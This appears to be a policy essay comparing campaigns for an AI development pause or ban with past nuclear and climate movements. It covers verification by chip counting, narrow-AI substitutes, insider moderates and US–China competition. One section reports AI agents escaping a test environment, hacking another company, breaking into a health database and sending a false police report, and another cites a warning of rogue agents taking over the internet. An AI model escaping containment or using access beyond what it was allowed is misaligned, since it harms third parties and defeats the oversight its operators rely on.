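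Moderates reply that slowing down would help a good deal. Amodei, as quoted by Huamani and Chan, thinks going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might greatly improve safety. He ranks possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. The next would require tests before release, followed by a speed limit on AI that improves itself and finally a full pause. Each step might allow more time for safety research or build trust for the next.

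The test-ban campaign gives reason to doubt that one step leads to the next, because the partial treaty reduced pressure for a full ban. But AI and nuclear weapons also differ less than they seem to. In the 1980s, destroying a tenth of the superpowers' warheads would not have saved their cities in a war. Arms control was valuable largely because it could make war less likely, and a modest rule on AI might likewise make a disaster less likely.

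### Years against months

In the comparison of the eight campaigns, half of the twelve dated results took nine years or more. AI campaigners may not have that long. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Two months later, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei warned that rogue AI agents might take over the internet in as little as six months.

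If these warnings are even roughly right, campaigners need a faster method than the persuasion that won same-sex marriage in the United States, which took more than 20 years. In the earlier cases, the quickest results mostly came from governments that were already preparing to act.

The speed of AI development also makes a demand go out of date. Forsberg's freeze meant much the same thing in 1984 as in 1980. But when PauseAI chose GPT-4 as its threshold, few models were more powerful, and many now are. A ban with a fixed threshold becomes more disruptive the longer it takes to pass. The newer wording, "advanced general-purpose AI", avoids this problem but does not specify a threshold.

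PauseAI Global replies that campaigners must organise before an opportunity appears so that they are ready to use it. Germany's response to Fukushima supports this, since the government acted within days. But by then the German anti-nuclear movement had been organising for 36 years and had helped to create a party that had already passed one law to phase out nuclear power.

Fast progress may also help the campaigners. On one day in September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind all endorsed slower development, although they had not agreed on what that meant. A one-year delay, which would hardly have mattered to a missile programme, could make a big difference in a field that changes every few months.

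### Harm already done and harm still feared

Opponents of nuclear tests could point to strontium-90 in milk, and climate campaigners can point to rising temperatures. The catastrophe that AI campaigners fear has not happened. The nuclear war that the freeze campaign feared had not happened either, but people knew what a nuclear weapon had done to Hiroshima.

Since July 2026, AI campaigners have had smaller harms to cite. That month, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and hacked another company. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies also cite incidents in which agents got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They argue that companies that cannot control today's models should not build stronger ones.

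The California Attorney General has drawn a narrower conclusion from the same events. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and describes the July attack as "entirely foreseeable". It blames OpenAI for using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. On this account, the problem is negligence, and a company could fix it while continuing to build more powerful models.

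Relying on the hacking incidents is risky for campaigners because better security could answer that argument. In 1963 the nuclear powers moved their tests underground, which removed the harm people could see but left the arms race in place. If AI companies learn to contain their test agents, the public may likewise lose interest while the systems keep getting stronger.

A movement can also succeed without a disaster. Harrison gives the example of genetically modified crops. European opinion turned against them in the late 1990s and governments stopped approving new ones, though nobody had shown that the crops caused large-scale harm. But shoppers gave up very little by refusing modified food, while many people would lose something useful if AI were less available.

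### A product with a billion users

More than a billion people use AI, whereas hardly anyone outside the armed forces had a use for a nuclear warhead. Fossil fuels are a closer comparison. Far more people approved of Extinction Rebellion's target of net-zero emissions by 2025 than said they would drive significantly less. Support for an AI ban could similarly fall once people had to give up a tool they use every day.

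How far support fell would depend on the ban. The ban Stop AI wants would take away existing products. A pause on training would let people keep the models they have, as the freeze would have left existing warheads in place and Britain's ban on new licences leaves existing oilfields open. People are less likely to defend a product they have never used. A pause would mostly deprive them of things that had not yet been developed, such as new medicines, and patients do not know which treatments they have missed.

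Stop AI argues that no cure AI might find is worth the risk of extinction, because nobody can prove that a superhuman system will stay safe forever. But nobody can prove this of any technology, so the argument depends on how likely one thinks extinction is.

Dependence on AI is also growing. PauseAI Global warns that as governments build AI into defence and other critical systems, they will find it harder to act against the companies that supply it. Energy policy offers some support for this, since Germany gave up nuclear power but France, which depended on it far more, did not.

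The growth of the AI industry has also created new opponents, because data centres are unpopular, as Berkowitz notes. Wine-growers helped to stop the reactor at Wyhl, and landowners fought the Keystone XL pipeline. Neither group needed to share the wider aims of the movement it helped. People who object to a local data centre might help the campaign for an AI ban in the same way. PauseAI Global is cautious about such alliances, because it wants to keep attention on catastrophic risk and fears that the industry will portray local protesters as saboteurs.

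### Whether narrow AI could be a substitute

Cheap wind and solar power made net zero look affordable because they produce the same electricity as coal. The obvious candidate for a similar substitute in AI is narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. PauseAI would exempt narrow systems such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. This exemption would protect some of the benefits voters care about most.

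A narrow AI system can't replace a general one that writes, translates and programs. For most users, the better substitute would be the general models they already have. Neither would satisfy investors who have paid for much more capable systems, or governments that hope for a military advantage.

The technical details can also undo the exemption. Stop AI says it would allow some specialised tools, but it would eventually limit the training of any neural network, the kind of program behind almost all modern AI, to 10¹² calculations. A modern phone can do that many in about a second, so the limit would ban nearly every useful neural network, including specialised ones. The group compares its limit to the speed of IBM's Watson computer, so it may have confused the total number of calculations with the number per second.

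PauseAI's *Theory of Change* cites as precedents the treaties that banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These treaties show that governments can agree to give up a technology. But manufacturers could replace CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans, and armies had other weapons, so neither treaty shows that governments will give up a technology they cannot replace.

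Substitutes can also defeat a ban's purpose, as underground testing did. If governments limited computing power, developers would have more reason to find algorithms that need less of it. Stop AI expects this and plans to lower the limit as algorithms improve.

### What inspectors could count

Satellites could count missile silos, and seismic monitors eventually became able to detect all but the smallest nuclear tests. Large-scale AI training also leaves physical traces. PauseAI set its 2024 threshold at 10²⁵ calculations. If one chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, roughly what a leading AI chip of 2023 managed in practice, a training run of that size takes:

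10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 290,000 days on a single chip

About 2,900 chips could finish the training run in 100 days. They would need a data centre and a lot of electricity, and only a few companies can make them. PauseAI therefore proposes tracking chips, monitoring energy use, inspecting data centres and chip factories, and encouraging whistleblowers.

If better algorithms produced an equally capable model with a tenth of the calculations, about 290 chips would be enough, and they would fit in one room. Inspectors who found them would also have to work out what the chips were running, and Scher acknowledges that benign AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work.

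PauseAI expects the problem to get worse because training a superintelligence might eventually cost a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware. It suggests limiting both the publication of new algorithms and improvements in computer hardware. Such rules would intrude on ordinary research and business far more than a few inspections of earthquake zones would have. A permanent ban would need these rules, which makes it much harder to enforce than a temporary ban that lasts only while dangerous training still needs large data centres.

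Campaigners can reply that people who argue about verification often have other motives too. The 1963 dispute over test inspections also reflected the Joint Chiefs' wider objections to a full test ban and Khrushchev's wish to hide how weak his forces were.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* have already asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing AI development. A ban would need many of the same tools, so this request from moderates could help the radicals. Studies of the radical flank effect examine whether radicals help moderates.

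### Moderates inside the companies

The movement for an AI ban is tiny compared with most of its predecessors. PauseAI Global says it has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, and that the largest AI safety protest so far, which it organised in London, drew 300 people. The freeze rally in New York drew nearly a million. A few people can still cause disruption, as Just Stop Oil did when it blocked the M25 with one or two people on each gantry, but most people had heard of that group. A group the public has barely heard of can neither make moderates look reasonable nor embarrass them, so any flank effect on public opinion is probably small for now.

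The moderates in the AI debate also differ from those in studies of the flank effect. Field studies examined Friends of the Earth and Fridays for Future, which were well known and independent of the industries they criticised. Laboratory studies mostly used invented groups, also of activists. In AI, many of the people asking for limits work for the companies concerned. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, for example. According to UnHerd, people in AI safety have traditionally worked with laboratories and think tanks, and have been cautious about campaigning because they want to be taken seriously.

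A positive flank effect could therefore benefit the companies that campaigners want to stop. Berkowitz describes Senator Bernie Sanders's push to outlaw the most advanced AI as the "more extreme alternative" to what the companies offered in September. He suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The effect would resemble that of the 1983 build-down, which gave senators a milder option and a reason not to vote for the freeze.

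But there is little evidence that Sanders's proposal caused the companies to change their position. It came about nine days before Amodei's essay, when the companies were also under other pressures. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity, members of Congress were demanding action, and the July attack was still in the news.

Allies inside the companies also have advantages that Friends of the Earth never had. These insiders know how the systems work, and politicians cannot easily dismiss them as ignorant of the technology. But they may be less willing to speak up if campaigners treat everyone in the industry as an enemy.

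PauseAI Global argues that expert allies are not enough without support from voters. At its conference in the European Parliament, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position but asked for more public support. This is one politician's remark, reported by a group raising money to build such support. But it fits Giugni's finding that policy change followed American ecology protests when the protesters had both political allies and favourable public opinion.

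### Companies, states and money

The freeze needed two governments to agree, while an AI ban would have to bind several competing companies and at least two rival states. The November lawsuit could stop only the five companies it names, all of them American. Amodei, as quoted by Berkowitz, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead, because otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead and threaten national security. David Sacks, a former Trump official, has made a similar objection to any slowdown.

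Voters raised the same objection to CND's demand that Britain disarm alone, and AI campaigners have moved towards Forsberg's answer. In 2024 PauseAI said that individual countries "can and should" pause immediately, though it did not expect them to keep pausing for long if others carried on. By 2026 PauseAI Global was asking for a binding international treaty rather than a unilateral pause. In *Pause World*, Elmore argues that even a treaty between the United States and China would relieve the pressure to build recklessly, and that other countries could join later.

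PauseAI Global also thinks the belief in an unstoppable race helps to create one. It notes that leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about catastrophic risk and that China's 2025 safety framework lists loss of control among the dangers. But it also cites reports that Beijing is preparing a $295 billion plan for data centres. None of this shows whether China would sign a treaty.

Competition law may forbid private companies to agree to slow down, a problem governments do not have. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over such an agreement. Amodei wants the government to exempt these agreements. Huamani and Chan report that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a few commercial rivals would then write the rules for everyone.

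A government can order its own companies to stop developing AI, whereas Reagan could not order the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the United States could halt much of the industry by law. Its present government has shown little interest in doing so. Swenson notes that President Trump has so far encouraged the companies to police themselves, although Democrats, who stress the need for regulation, won control of Congress in November.

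Some critics of the comparison say that no earlier campaign faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. Harrison replies that earlier industries also had great sums at stake. In 2010 Germany extended the lives of its reactors, which offered the utilities about €73 billion in extra profits, but the government reversed the decision the next year. An industry can therefore lose even when it has a fortune to protect, though in Germany this took a nuclear accident and the state later paid compensation.

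Harrison accepts that AI may matter more strategically than the earlier technologies. That strategic importance is a bigger obstacle to a ban than the money. Germany could close its reactors without fearing that France would use French reactors against it, but American officials expect China to turn advanced AI into military power.
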